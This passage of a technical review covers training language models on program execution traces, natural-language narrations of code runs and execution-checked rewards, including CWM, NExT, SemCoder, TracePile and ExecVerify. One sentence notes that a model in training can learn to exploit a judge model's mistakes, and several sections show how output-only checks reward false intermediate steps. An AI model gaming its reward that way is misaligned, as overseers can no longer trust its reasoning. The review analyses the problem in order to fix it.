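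One reason for choosing mid-training is that it allows more data. Thirty percent of 5 trillion tokens is 1.5 trillion, fifteen times the total used in CWM's later supervised fine-tuning. Mid-training also suits long examples better, because the researchers raised the model's context limit from about 8,000 tokens to about 131,000 during that stage.

Copet and colleagues also argue that early exposure to traces shapes the model's internal representations before later training builds on them. They expect that if a model can already predict how its environment behaves, reinforcement learning can focus on teaching it which actions earn a reward. This is plausible, and smaller models trained on traces in mid-training did become much better at predicting outputs. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model that was given the same traces only in fine-tuning, so there is no direct evidence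 that mid-training is the better stage to introduce them.

### How many steps match the interpreter

To test CWM's simulated runs, Copet and colleagues gave it a function and an input and had it write the whole trace using greedy decoding, which always picks the token the model rates most probable. They then compared its frames with the interpreter's, on CRUXEval and on validation functions held out from their own collection.

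| What they measured | CRUXEval | Own functions |
|---|---|---|
| States that match exactly | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Actions that match exactly | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| Variables in a state with the right name and value | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Final outputs that are right | 88.0% | 94.4% |

At least 99.6% of the traces followed the required notation, so formatting was rarely the problem. The state and action scores both measure step accuracy, and the last row shows outcome accuracy. Copet and colleagues don't report process accuracy, which matters most to someone relying on the model's account of a run.

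The share of traces with every state correct can't be higher than 88.0% on CRUXEval, since a trace with a wrong output has at least one wrong state. How far below 88.0% it is depends on which traces contain the errors. On average, 3.1% of the states in a trace are wrong. If all of these were in the 12% of traces with a wrong output, about a quarter of the states in those traces would be wrong. This is quite possible, because one early mistake can make many later states wrong. In that case, nearly every trace with the right output could also have the right states.

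The same averages also allow a much worse result. A typical trace has roughly 19 frames, judging by its token count. If only a tenth of the states are wrong in the runs with a wrong output, and each of the other false states is in a different run, then about 40% of the runs with the right output would contain a false state.

The first case seems closer to the truth, because in Execution Tuning's compact format, which resembles CWM's, outcome accuracy on CRUXEval-O was only 3 points higher than process accuracy. But that result comes from different models, and Copet and colleagues could settle the question using the traces they already have.

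The dots probably inflate the state score as well. Suppose the model writes `total = 4` where the table above has `total = 3`. In the next four frames, `total` doesn't change, so both the model's trace and the reference trace show dots. If the researchers compared the frames as written, which the short average length of a state suggests they did, all four would count as matches even though the running total is wrong in each. In the full format, all four would count as errors. So it isn't safe to compare CWM's 96.9% with the 86.4% that Armengol-Estapé and colleagues measured for the full format.

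### Writing a trace or reasoning freely

Copet and colleagues compared four ways for CWM to predict a function's output on CRUXEval-O. The model can answer immediately, reason in ordinary language at any length before answering, write every frame of the trace, or use trace notation to go straight from the call to the return value. They tested all four after supervised fine-tuning and again after the reinforcement learning that followed.

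| How the model answers | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Jump to the return value, in trace notation | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Free reasoning, then the answer | 83.3% | 94.3% |

The trace notation doesn't help by itself. When the model has to jump straight to the return value, it does worse than when it simply answers the question. Writing the frames in between adds nearly 30 points. So even after training on an enormous number of traces, CWM still does much better when it writes out the intermediate states. (The direct answers seem to depend a lot on the prompt. In another test in the same paper, CWM scored 83.4% on CRUXEval-O with its reasoning mode switched off.)

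After fine-tuning, full traces scored 4 points higher than free reasoning. Reinforcement learning then put free reasoning ahead, raising its score by 11 points while barely changing the trace score.

This isn't surprising, because none of the tasks in this phase of training rewarded a correct trace. The model was trained on contest problems, mathematics and software repair. It reasoned freely before answering, and the reward depended on its final program, answer or repair. A third of the phase's training data repeated earlier material, which may be why the model could still write traces at all.

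When reasoning freely, the model can also recheck a calculation or split a complicated line into smaller steps, whereas in a trace it gets one attempt at each line. In one published example, the model makes a mistake in a trace on a line that combines several operations, but gets it right in free reasoning by splitting the line up. In another, where a loop repeatedly inserts items into a list, only the trace is correct.

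Free reasoning gave wrong answers 5.7% of the time, compared with 12.3% for full traces. But it used about 2.3 times as many tokens, averaging 1,164 per answer instead of 497.

The 94.3% measures only outcome accuracy, because nobody compared the values in the free reasoning with the interpreter's. The model may have learned to state more true values, or to notice and repair its mistakes before the end. It may also have become better at reaching the right answer despite false steps. Copet and colleagues considered this last possibility in mathematics, where they removed problems that the model could already solve every time without reasoning, partly to avoid rewarding bad reasoning followed by a memorised answer. False steps are easier to find in a trace, because a short program can check each frame against a real run. To check free prose, a person or another model must first work out which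 values the prose gives and for which point in the run.

CWM can also combine the two modes. In an early demonstration, Copet and colleagues put an example trace in the prompt, and CWM reasoned about a function in words, then wrote a trace to confirm the result. They give no accuracy figures for this.

### The neural debugger

A line-by-line trace is a slow way to find out one thing about a long run. Programmers normally use a debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen point and shows its variables. Copet and colleagues showed that users could steer CWM in roughly this way by stopping and restarting its traces. In their example, the model counts the letter "r" in "strawberry". They say they chose it partly because the model happened to fill in the right letter as the starting argument.

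In 2026, Beck and colleagues trained models specifically for this use, which they call neural debuggers. The action in CWM is the line of code that runs, but in a neural debugger it is a command from the user, and the line of code becomes part of the state that the model has to predict. T(s, a) is therefore the program's state at the point where a real debugger would next pause after that command.

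The models accept five commands. The examples assume that a main program calls `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])`.

| Command | Where the run pauses next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Step into | at the next event, even inside another function | from the call to the start of `sum_odd` |
| Step over | at the next line of the same function | from the call to the line after it |
| Step return | where the current function returns | `sum_odd` returns 8 |
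| Breakpoint | the next time a chosen line is about to run | for line 5: total = 0, n = 3 |
| Continue | at the end of the program | it ends normally, with an error or never |

A second breakpoint on line 5 gives total = 3 and n = 5, skipping the pass for 4. The model has to predict these values without writing any of the lines in between.

To make training data, Beck and colleagues used the call and return events in CWM's function and repository traces to work out which lines belonged to which call. They arranged the lines in a tree, where the lines of a called function are one level below the line that called it. The tree makes each debugger command simple to define. For example, "step over" never moves down a level.

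A random procedure picked the commands, because the researchers wanted the models to learn what each command leads to rather than how a skilled programmer would use it. Half the time it chose only between stepping into and stepping over, because jumps skip so much of a run that the examples would otherwise be very short. The resulting data contains about 115 billion tokens, including runs in reverse. The researchers trained CWM on 50 billion tokens of this kind and also trained much smaller 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch.

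To measure accuracy, they gave the models 800 recorded sessions for each command, cut off just after the command, and counted a prediction as right only if the whole next state matched. The 32-billion-parameter model was right more than 90% of the time for each of the first four commands in the table. After the same 50 billion tokens of training, the small model did about 5 points worse on steps and over 15 points worse on jumps, though longer training closed much of the gap. Most errors were in variable values and return values. The models predicted which line came next much more reliably, as Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had also found.

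In this test, everything before the command came from a real run. In actual use, the model would build on its own earlier predictions, so its errors would compound. A debugger session usually has fewer commands than a full trace has lines, but the jump each command makes is harder to predict than a single line.

Beck and colleagues also tested the jumps on CRUXEval. The models had to go from the start of the function to its output in one command, or from the output back to an input that would produce it.

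| Model | Output, by step return | Output, by breakpoint | Input, in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 34.4% | 44.9% | 40.7% |
| 1.8 billion parameters, 150 billion tokens | 48.0% | 57.7% | 53.6% |
| CWM, 50 billion more tokens | 77.9% | 83.2% | 66.5% |

The original CWM scored 58.1% when it had to jump to the return value, so training on jumps added almost 20 points. The trained model still scores about 10 points lower when jumping than with a full trace. The breakpoint result is higher partly because the prompt specifies the line with the return statement, which reveals where the run will end up.

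Predicting an input from an output is harder to score, because many inputs can give the same output. For example, `sum_odd` returns 8 for both [3, 4, 5] and [1, 7]. Beck and colleagues therefore ran the function on each input the model proposed and counted the input as correct if it produced the given output. By this rule the large model was right 66.5% of the time, although it proposed the original input only 23.1% of the time.

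Accuracy fell as the jumps got longer. The models predicted the output more accurately when the prompt included more of the true intermediate states, and the small models depended on these states more. A user could check a long jump by stepping through the same code line by line, but the model would predict those states separately, and they might not lead to the state it predicted for the jump. Beck and colleagues don't report how often the two predictions agree.

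## How are traces turned into reasoning in ordinary language?

A raw trace looks like almost nothing else a language model writes. When a model works on a maths question or plans a change to a program, it reasons in sentences. Even CWM, by the end of its training, predicted outputs better in free prose than in trace notation. Several groups have therefore trained models on natural-language traces, which narrate a run step by step in prose and are written from the interpreter's record or checked against it. Another language model nearly always writes these texts, since people could not write millions of them by hand. This brings back the original problem, because language models write false steps.

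### Why put a trace into words?

In prose, the call `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])` might read like this:

> The total starts at 0. The first number, 3, is odd, so the total becomes 3. The next number, 4, is even, so the total stays at 3. The last number, 5, is odd, so the total becomes 8, and the function returns 8.

In *CWM*, Copet and colleagues explain why they wanted text of this kind as well as raw traces. Prose is closer to the way a model reasons elsewhere, so they hope the model will apply what it learns to other tasks more easily. Prose can also skip repetition. For a list of a thousand numbers, a trace repeats the same few lines a thousand times, whereas prose can describe two passes and then jump to the end of the loop. Prose can also include the purpose of a step. For example, the trace contains only the totals 3, 3 and 8, but a prose explanation can add that `total` holds the sum of the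 odd numbers so far after every pass. Programmers call this an invariant, a statement that is true every time the run reaches the same point.

Some evidence suggests that the format matters. Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on raw traces of programs that solve puzzles, maths problems and scientific calculations. Its average over seven reasoning scores fell from 56.7% to 36.4%, with the largest drop on one set of maths problems, from 59.5% to 3.1%. When they used prose versions of the traces instead, the average rose to 58.5%. But the fine-tuning data contained only traces. CWM's developers mixed their traces with large amounts of ordinary text and code, so translating traces into prose isn't the only way to limit the damage.

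Prose can skip repetitive steps and explain purposes and invariants, but this also makes it harder to check against the interpreter's record. If a description skips forty passes of a loop, it contains nothing to compare with the record of those passes. When it explains a purpose or an invariant, the record has no matching entry.

### Explaining a bug with the trace in view

*NExT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024) used traces to teach program repair. The model gets a task description, an incorrect program, some tests, and the trace of each test. It has to write a rationale that explains the bug in words, and then a corrected program. The trace is part of the input, so the model doesn't have to predict it.

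To save space, the researchers write the trace into the program as comments. Suppose someone typed `total = n` in `sum_odd` instead of `total += n`, so the function returns 5 where it should return 8. In their format, the trace looks roughly like this:

```python
def sum_odd(nums):        # (0) nums=[3, 4, 5];
    total = 0             # (1) total=0;
    for n in nums:        # (2) n=3; (4) n=4; (5) n=5; (7) NO_CHANGE;
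        if n % 2 == 1:
            total = n     # (3) total=3; (6) total=5;
    return total          # (8) __return__=5;
```

The numbers in brackets give the order of events. The tracer doesn't record whether an `if` condition held, but a reader can work it out from the order. Step 5 comes right after step 4, so the line under the `if` didn't run for the value 4. For longer loops, the comments give only the first few passes and the last one. With this format, 95% of the repair tasks fit in 2,048 tokens, compared with 60% in the scratchpad format of Nye and colleagues. A good rationale for this bug would cite step 6, where `total` goes from 3 to 5 although 3 plus 5 is 8.

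A model can describe a trace wrongly even when it is given the trace. Before doing any training, Ni and colleagues gave traces to six models and asked them either for a repair alone or for a rationale followed by a repair. On average, writing a rationale made almost no difference to the repair rate on one set of tasks and lowered it by about 8 percentage points on another. PaLM 2-L, the Google model they later trained, mentioned exceptions that were not in the trace. Only around 30% of the rationales they sampled from it explained the error correctly.

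The training is a loop in which the model learns from its own successes:

1. The researchers pick the tasks that the untrained model repairs at most 10% of the time.
2. The model writes 32 rationales and repairs for each task (96 in the first round, with three worked examples in the prompt).
3. The researchers run every repaired program on the tests and discard the attempts that fail.
4. They keep up to three successful attempts per task, each with its rationale, and fine-tune the original model on them.
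5. The improved model writes the next round of attempts. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that does best on a separate set of tasks.

Nothing in this loop checks the rationale. Ni and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the rationales improve anyway.

On MBPP-R, a set of 1,468 faulty solutions to MBPP problems, the share of tasks that PaLM 2-L repaired in a single attempt rose 26.1 points, from 23.2% to 49.3%. For HumanEvalFix-Plus, a set of 164 faulty programs from another source, the paper's text reports a gain of 14.3 points, but its tables show a gain of 10.3 points, from 32.2% to 42.5%. When the model always picks its most probable token, the gain on HumanEvalFix-Plus is only 3 points.

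These baselines all come from the untrained model writing rationales, which it does badly. On HumanEvalFix-Plus, the same untrained model repaired 45.3% of the programs when it saw the traces and wrote no rationale, more than the trained model repaired with one. A version trained to write only repairs did slightly better than NExT in a single attempt on both sets, but NExT was ahead when each model had 25 attempts at a task (79.4% against 71.8% on MBPP-R). So the rationales seem to make the model's attempts more varied rather than more accurate. The traces helped more clearly, since a version that trained and worked without them repaired 44.1% of the MBPP-R tasks.

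Ni and colleagues judged the quality of the rationales by giving them to two smaller models and measuring how often those models repaired the program. The repair rate rose from 22.5% with the untrained model's rationales to 28.8% with NExT's. This measures quality only indirectly, because a rationale can suggest the right repair even if it misdescribes the program's execution.

People also rated the rationales for 104 tasks, without knowing which model had written each one. They judged whether each rationale explained the bug correctly and suggested a good repair, giving half marks for partly correct answers. PaLM 2-L scored 34.9% before NExT training and 50.5% after it, while GPT-3.5 scored 51.9%. The raters could see whether each repair had worked, which may have influenced them. Even so, the training did improve the explanations, though the trained model still lost about half the marks.

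A test of the repair can miss a false step in the rationale, as one of the trained model's published rationales shows. The faulty program adds up the digits of 345 but divides by 10 without rounding down, so the number goes from 345 to 34.5. According to the rationale, the program then adds the second digit, 4, to the 5 it already has and reaches 9.5. The program actually adds 4.5. The total is right, but the stated step is false and would give 9, an inconsistency much like the jump from 7 to 8 in `sum_odd`. The training loop would still have kept this rationale because the repair is correct.

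### Narrating a run from the code alone

In other pipelines, a strong model reads a program and describes how it runs without seeing a trace, and the interpreter is used only as a check. Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) made the training texts for *SEMCODER* this way. They had GPT-3.5-turbo invent programming problems and GPT-4o-mini solve them, and kept the solutions that ran without errors, about 32,000. From these they selected programs that use no randomness or outside resources such as files, and generated more inputs for each.

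GPT-4o-mini also wrote the narrations, which the researchers call monologues. A forward monologue starts from the code and an input. It goes through the lines that change something, describes each pass of a loop with its values, and ends with a predicted output. The researchers ran the program and kept the monologue only if its prediction matched the actual output, which left 29,945 monologues.

A backward monologue starts from the output and looks for an input that would produce it. Often the output doesn't determine the earlier states, so the text describes what they must have in common. Nobody can recover the original list from `sum_odd`'s output of 8, but the list's odd numbers must add up to 8, so there must be an even number of them. The monologue then proposes a concrete list that fits, such as [3, 5]. A raw trace can't express "an even number of odd numbers". Ding and colleagues kept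 31,022 backward monologues after a similar check.

SemCoder is a version of DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, an open code model, that was further trained on the monologues and ordinary programming tasks. It correctly predicted 65.1% of the outputs in CRUXEval-O, while the original model got 41.2% with worked examples in its prompt. Most of the gain depends on writing the monologue. When both models answered directly, SemCoder scored 47.9% and the original model 43.6%.

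Ding and colleagues also compared monologues with other ways of writing down a run. They fine-tuned the same base model on the same programs in each format:

| Training format | CRUXEval, input | CRUXEval-O | LiveCodeBench, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, examples in the prompt | 39.5% | 41.2% | 36.1% |
| Scratchpad | 48.8% | 50.6% | 39.9% |
| NExT's comments | 49.4% | 50.9% | 32.2% |
| Concise trace | 52.1% | 55.6% | 35.9% |
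| Monologue | 61.8% | 63.5% | 58.5% |

The monologues perform best by a wide margin, although they are the only format in the table that can contain false steps. Ding and colleagues read some of them and found the reasoning "occasionally flawed", with wrong assumptions about the code that still led to the right result, but they don't say how often this happened. They attribute the advantage to monologues leaving out redundant values and explaining how one state leads to the next.

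There are other possible explanations. The monologues come from a much stronger model, so the student may have picked up its general way of reasoning. One objection to SFT is that it only teaches a model to imitate its teacher's text. The raw formats may also need more data. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues' scratchpad-like format scored about 15 points higher on CRUXEval-O than these monologues, but they trained a different model on about fifty times as many runs. A later, independent comparison of trace formats is discussed with the evidence on writing and repairing code.

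In *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also had a model describe program runs by working from the code, but they checked more than the output. Their dataset, TracePile, has 2.6 million texts. About 480,000 concern programs from the contest site Codeforces, 950,000 concern 30 textbook algorithms, such as sorting and graph search, and 1.17 million concern code that solves maths problems.

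For variety, the researchers had a model rewrite some of the programs, such as by turning a function that calls itself into a loop. They also added questions about the middle of a run, such as what is on a graph search's stack after a particular step, rather than only what the search returns. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, then narrated each run, with two human-written examples as a guide. The researchers had it attempt each narration five times because many runs were too hard for it to get right the first time.

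For algorithmic tasks, the model had to narrate the run and list the successive states of the variables in a structured form. The researchers compared this list and the final output with a log of the real run and dropped texts that didn't match. For the maths programs, which account for 45% of the dataset, they compared only the final result. After the check, they turned the structured lists back into sentences, because models trained on the lists sometimes produced malformed answers on other tasks.

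The gains depend heavily on the base model. After further pretraining on TracePile, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 57.4% to 64.8% on average over nine maths tests, while Qwen2.5-7B, which started much higher, improved from 77.6% to 78.8%. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on TracePile and then on general instructions, and compared them with models fine-tuned only on the general instructions. On CRUXEval, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.9% with TracePile and 33.5% without it, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 56.4% with it and 52.8% without. Some scores fell, including the Llama model's on maths questions about tables, from 69.6% to 57.2%.

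Chen and colleagues also replaced TracePile with CodeI/O, a dataset from other researchers in which a teacher model reasons from code to an output and nobody checks the intermediate states. After training on CodeI/O, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B correctly predicted 17.6% of the outputs in a LiveCodeBench test, compared with 35.5% after TracePile and 29.8% with neither dataset. The two datasets also differ in their programs, questions and teachers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking the states. A fairer test would be to train one model on TracePile as it is and another on the same texts with only the output check.

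### Translating a recorded trace

Jung and colleagues gave the trace to the model that writes the prose, so it didn't have to work out any values itself. They took programs with matching questions and inputs from the collection behind CodeI/O and ran them under Snoop, a Python tool that prints every executed line and every changed variable. They left out programs that use random numbers, and runs that raised an error, took more than five seconds or produced more than 300 lines of trace.

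Qwen3-32B then translated each trace into ordinary language. The prompt tells it to use the exact values from the trace, to write no code, and to write as if it were working through the program without help. The student model won't have a trace when it answers a question, so training it on phrases like "according to the trace" would teach it to refer to something it doesn't have.

This gave about 15,000 texts. All the filters Jung and colleagues describe apply before the translation, so they rely on the translator to copy the values correctly.

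| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-4B, average of seven scores | Qwen3-8B, average of seven scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 58.2% |
| Code that solves the problem | 47.2% | 45.7% |
| Raw traces | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| CodeI/O method | 56.9% | 57.8% |
| Translated traces | 58.5% | 61.5% |

The CodeI/O row is the most useful comparison because it uses the same source programs, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher but no traces. Training on translated traces gave a higher average score than CodeI/O, by 1.6 points for the smaller model and 3.7 points for the larger one. Much of the larger model's gain comes from coding questions, where it scored 58.2% after training on translated traces and 37.1% after CodeI/O. The trained models' answers were also shorter, by roughly 20% for the smaller model and 30% for the larger.

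Copet and colleagues used the same approach on a far larger scale for CWM. They had Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, rewrite traces from their function and contest collections, and dropped every text whose final output differed from the real one. This left 75 million texts about functions and 110,000 about contest programs. They didn't check the intermediate values, although they had the traces to do so. CWM was tested on free reasoning after all its other training too, so its high score doesn't measure what these texts contributed.

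In *The Imitation Game* (2026), Zhang, Liao and colleagues go further and remove the program from the text altogether. Their method, MIMIC, hides it inside an everyday story. They chose this approach because they had found that a Qwen3 model often tries to write code when given a contest problem, even when the question asks only for the answer to one case. With the original problem statements, it did this 38.7% of the time, and it was right less often when it did.

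A language model first reduces a Codeforces problem to its mathematical core, then works that into a passage from educational text. For example, `sum_odd` could become a question about how many pupils play in a competition when teams of 3, 4 and 5 pupils sign up but only teams with an odd number of pupils may play. The researchers examine the branches of an accepted solution to choose inputs that run different parts of it, and put each input into the story. With these stories, the model tried to write code in only 0.7% of cases.

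They also add instructions to the solution code so that it prints its state at meaningful points. Running it gives the right answer and a series of intermediate values, which a language model turns into a written solution. The method section calls the results verified pairs, but the program is the only thing it describes running, and it doesn't mention comparing the finished prose with the recorded values. The story can also introduce mistakes. If it leaves out a rule or gets a number wrong, every value in the written solution can match the program and still be wrong for the question.

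After fine-tuning on these texts, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 58.9% to 61.6% on six general reasoning tests and from 64.2% to 65.0% on four maths tests. On CRUXEval, its score rose only from 69.3% to 70.8%, and the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, another of the three base models, fell from 44.8% to 38.9%. Reinforcement learning on the same questions gave larger gains on most of these measures.

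Zhang and colleagues report that MIMIC beats TracePile's method and Jung and colleagues' method, but these comparisons need care. The row of scores for TracePile's method on Qwen3-4B is identical to a row in another table for the same model trained on raw Codeforces problems, so at least one must be mislabelled. Zhang and colleagues also found that their version of Jung and colleagues' method lowered Qwen3-4B's general reasoning average by almost 12 points, whereas Jung and colleagues found a small gain. The two groups used different tests and probably different settings, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

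### Which false steps get past the checks

The pipelines differ in how the prose comes about and in what happens to it afterwards:

| Training texts | Writer | What the writer sees | Check on the finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT | the model in training | faulty program and its traces | the repaired program passes the tests |
| SemCoder, forward | GPT-4o-mini | code and input | the final output matches |
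| TracePile, maths | Qwen2.5-72B | code and question | the final result matches |
| TracePile, algorithms | Qwen2.5-72B | code and question | the final output and the listed states match |
| Grounded Supervision | Qwen3-32B | full trace | none described |
| CWM | Qwen3-32B | full trace | the final output matches |
| MIMIC | a language model | states at chosen points | none described in the method |

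To see what these checks can catch, take four narrations of `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])` that differ in what they say about the 4:

| What the text says about the 4 | Output it gives | Output check | Check of listed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 is even, so the total stays at 3 | 8 | keeps it | keeps it |
| adding 4 brings the total to 7 | 8 | keeps it | drops it |
| adding 4 brings the total to 7 | 12 | drops it | drops it |
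| 4 is smaller than 5, so the total stays at 3 | 8 | keeps it | keeps it |

An output check keeps the second text, which reaches 8 despite a false step. It drops the third, which makes the same mistake but then adds correctly and so gets the wrong output. The student then learns to reproduce the second text, including the 7 and the unexplained jump to 8. TracePile's comparison for algorithms would detect the false step, because the text lists 0, 3, 7, 8 where the log has 0, 3, 3, 8.

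The fourth text passes both checks. Its values are all correct, but its reason is wrong, since `sum_odd` never compares two elements of the list. Reasons are a large part of what prose adds to a trace, but none of these pipelines tests them.

Jung and colleagues' own data give an idea of how common such texts are. After building their dataset, they had Qwen3-32B compare the final answers with the true ones, and had OpenAI's o3 look for errors in the steps of 200 randomly chosen texts. They ran the same checks on texts from the CodeI/O method.

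| Texts | Right final output | No error found in the steps |
|---|---|---|
| CodeI/O method | 87.3% | 73.0% |
| Translated traces | 98.3% | 91.5% |

(The caption refers to LiveBench, one of their benchmarks, but the figures must describe the training texts, because the trained models score far below 98% on LiveBench.)

So a translator with the full trace in its prompt still made a mistake in about one text in twelve. These figures also allow an estimate of how much an output check would help. Let f be the share of texts with a faulty step and w the share with a wrong output. Even if every text with a wrong output also has a faulty step, dropping those texts removes only w from f. The share of faulty texts among those that remain is therefore at least

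(f − w) / (1 − w)

With the CodeI/O method, 27.0% of the texts contain an error and 12.7% give a wrong answer, so at least 16.4% of the texts with a right answer, about one in six, would still contain an error. For translated traces, 8.5% contain an error and 1.7% give a wrong answer, which lowers that share to 6.9%. Checking the output would remove at most a fifth of the faulty translations, because a translator that can copy the answer from the end of the trace rarely gets it wrong, even if it makes mistakes earlier in the text.

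CWM's prose comes from the same translator model with an output check of this kind. If the 6.9% error rate also applied here, more than 5 million of CWM's 75 million texts about functions would contain an error. The rate may well be different, since the programs and prompts differ and the translator ran with its reasoning mode off. The estimate is also based on o3's review of 200 texts per method, and o3 can miss errors or report false ones. A program that extracts the stated values and looks them up in the trace would be more reliable than o3 for checking values, but not for checking reasons.

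It also isn't clear how much such errors harm the student. Training on SemCoder's monologues led to better output prediction than training on raw traces, despite the monologues' flaws. But output prediction scores can't show whether the student also learned the teacher's false steps.

To answer that, researchers would have to check what the trained models write. Ni and colleagues come closest with their human ratings, but their raters judged whole explanations and didn't check each value against the interpreter. The main results for the other natural-language datasets are scores for final answers. Chen and colleagues could do better by asking a trained model for the same list of states they required from the teacher and comparing it with the log.

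## Can reinforcement learning reward true intermediate steps?

Nearly all the methods so far rely on SFT. In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that SFT can teach a model to match its teacher's explanations without understanding how the code runs. They instead ask the model questions about single execution steps, check its answers against the interpreter's, and use the share it gets right as part of the reward.

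### What SFT and output-only rewards miss

SFT tries to reduce a number called the loss. For a text with tokens t₁ to tₙ, it is

loss = −log p(t₁) − log p(t₂) − … − log p(tₙ)

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the teacher's next token after seeing the teacher's earlier ones. The formula treats all tokens alike. Suppose the teacher wrote "4 is even, so the total stays at 3". If the model is split evenly between "3" and "7", that token adds 0.69 to the loss. If it is split evenly between "stays" and "remains", that also adds 0.69, although either word would be true.

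SFT still teaches values, because the loss falls as the model assigns more probability to a correct value such as 3. But prose contains many more words than values, so much of the training may go toward learning phrasing. This is less of a problem for raw traces, where almost every token is a value or a piece of code.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) give some evidence for this from mathematics in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 correct solutions by a stronger model, which raised its average on four maths tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. When they trained it on the same solutions with 70% of the digits randomised, it still scored 62.0%. When they shuffled the steps instead, it scored 56.1%, no better than before training. Most of the gain therefore came from how the solutions were organised rather than from their numbers,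 though the score fell to 2.7% when every digit was randomised. The base model could already do arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to a model that is still learning what Python does.

An output-only reward has the opposite gap, since it depends on neither the phrasing nor the truth of the steps. Most of the work described here uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at one problem. It makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If all the attempts reach the right output, they all get the same output-only reward and the model learns nothing from the group, even if half the attempts contain false steps.

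Another model could judge the steps, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such judges can be biased and that a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. When the steps describe a program's execution, the interpreter can check them instead.

### How ExecVerify makes its programs and questions

GRPO needs problems that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Tang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the open model they later trained, solved about 70% of a sample of SemCoder's training problems in one attempt. Even the much larger QwQ-32B failed on 52% of a sample from CodeI/O. They therefore made their own programs.

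They had QwQ-32B write code for each of Python's built-in types and methods under set constraints. For example, one program had to call the string method `rstrip` several times, use at least one other built-in method and contain an `if` inside a `for` loop. The constraints progress from a single method call to nested loops and branches, which about 65% of the final programs contain. The programs average ten lines, and nearly half are about strings, where Execution Tuning's models made most of their mistakes.

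QwQ-32B also wrote an input for each program and then a changed version of that input, such as a longer string. This gave about 480,000 examples. Tang and colleagues ran them all and dropped those that crashed, took too long or printed too much, which left 393,000. They then had the 7-billion-parameter model predict each output ten times and kept the examples it got right at most three times, about 119,000. This filter removes easy problems but keeps those the model never got right, some of which may be too hard to learn from.

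Before RL, ExecVerify fine-tunes the model on 30,000 examples of a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers kept only examples with a correct final answer, so the reasoning can still contain false steps. This warm-up is the kind of imitation that ExecVerify criticises, but Tang and colleagues argue that a model would struggle to discover these ways of reasoning through RL alone.

The RL uses another 30,000 examples, half of them about predicting outputs. For these, a program turns the execution trace into questions by fixed rules. Whenever a line changes a variable, it generates a question about the variable's new value and type. After every `if`, `for` or `while` line, and whenever the run jumps back to an earlier line, it generates a question about which line runs next. For `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])`, two of the questions would be:

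| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What are the value and type of `total` after line 5 runs for the second time? | `8; int` |
| Which line runs immediately after line 4 runs for the second time? | `for n in nums:` |

These rules yield fifteen questions for the call, six about variables and nine about the next line. Training uses a random sample of up to ten questions per program, 7.8 on average.

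### How the white-box reward works

Tang and colleagues call their reward a white-box reward because it also checks what happens inside the run. Its formula is

R = 2((1 − a) R_output + a R_white)

R_output is 1 if the predicted output is right and 0 if it is wrong. R_white is the share of the sampled questions that the model answers correctly, and the weight a sets how much that share counts. With a = 0.5, the paper's value, a right output with three of five questions right receives a reward of 2(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1.6. A wrong output with all five questions right receives 2(0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.0.

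| Output | Questions right | White-box reward | Output-only reward, same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| right | 3 of 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| right | 0 of 5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| wrong | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| wrong | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 |

A correct output with no true steps earns the same reward as a wrong output with all true steps. Increasing a would give the true steps more weight, but the results hardly changed when the researchers set it to 0.25 or 0.75.

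Suppose the model computes the totals in `sum_odd` as 3, 7, 8 and answers accordingly. It would get both questions in the example wrong, because it counts line 5 as having run for the 4 and so gives 7 as the total after that line's second run. A random sample of ten of the fifteen questions includes at least one of these two about 90% of the time. When it does, the model loses only 0.1 or 0.2 of its 2 points, but under GRPO this can be enough to put the attempt below an otherwise equal one.

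The reward is still a single number for the whole attempt. If an attempt scores 1.9 and the others average 1.5, the update makes all of its text more likely, including the wrong answer.

In the other half of the RL examples, the model predicts an input from an output. Several inputs may produce the same output, each with its own trace, so these examples include no questions about intermediate steps. The reward is 2 if the proposed input produces the given output and 0 otherwise.

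### What REval measures

To see whether the model had learned about steps as well as outputs, Tang and colleagues used REval, a benchmark by Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (not the group behind TracePile). It has 3,152 problems based on hand-written Python functions and classes, and four tasks:

| Task | What the model predicts | For `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])` |
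|---|---|---|
| Coverage | whether a given line runs | line 5 runs |
| State | a variable's value and type after a given line | after line 2, `total` is 0, an integer |
| Path | which line runs next | after line 2 comes line 3 |
| Output | the result | 8 |

A state answer counts only if both the value and the type are right. Coverage is a yes-or-no question, so guessing can score around half. Path was the hardest task for the fifteen models tested in 2024, which averaged 19.4% on it and 61.8% on output.

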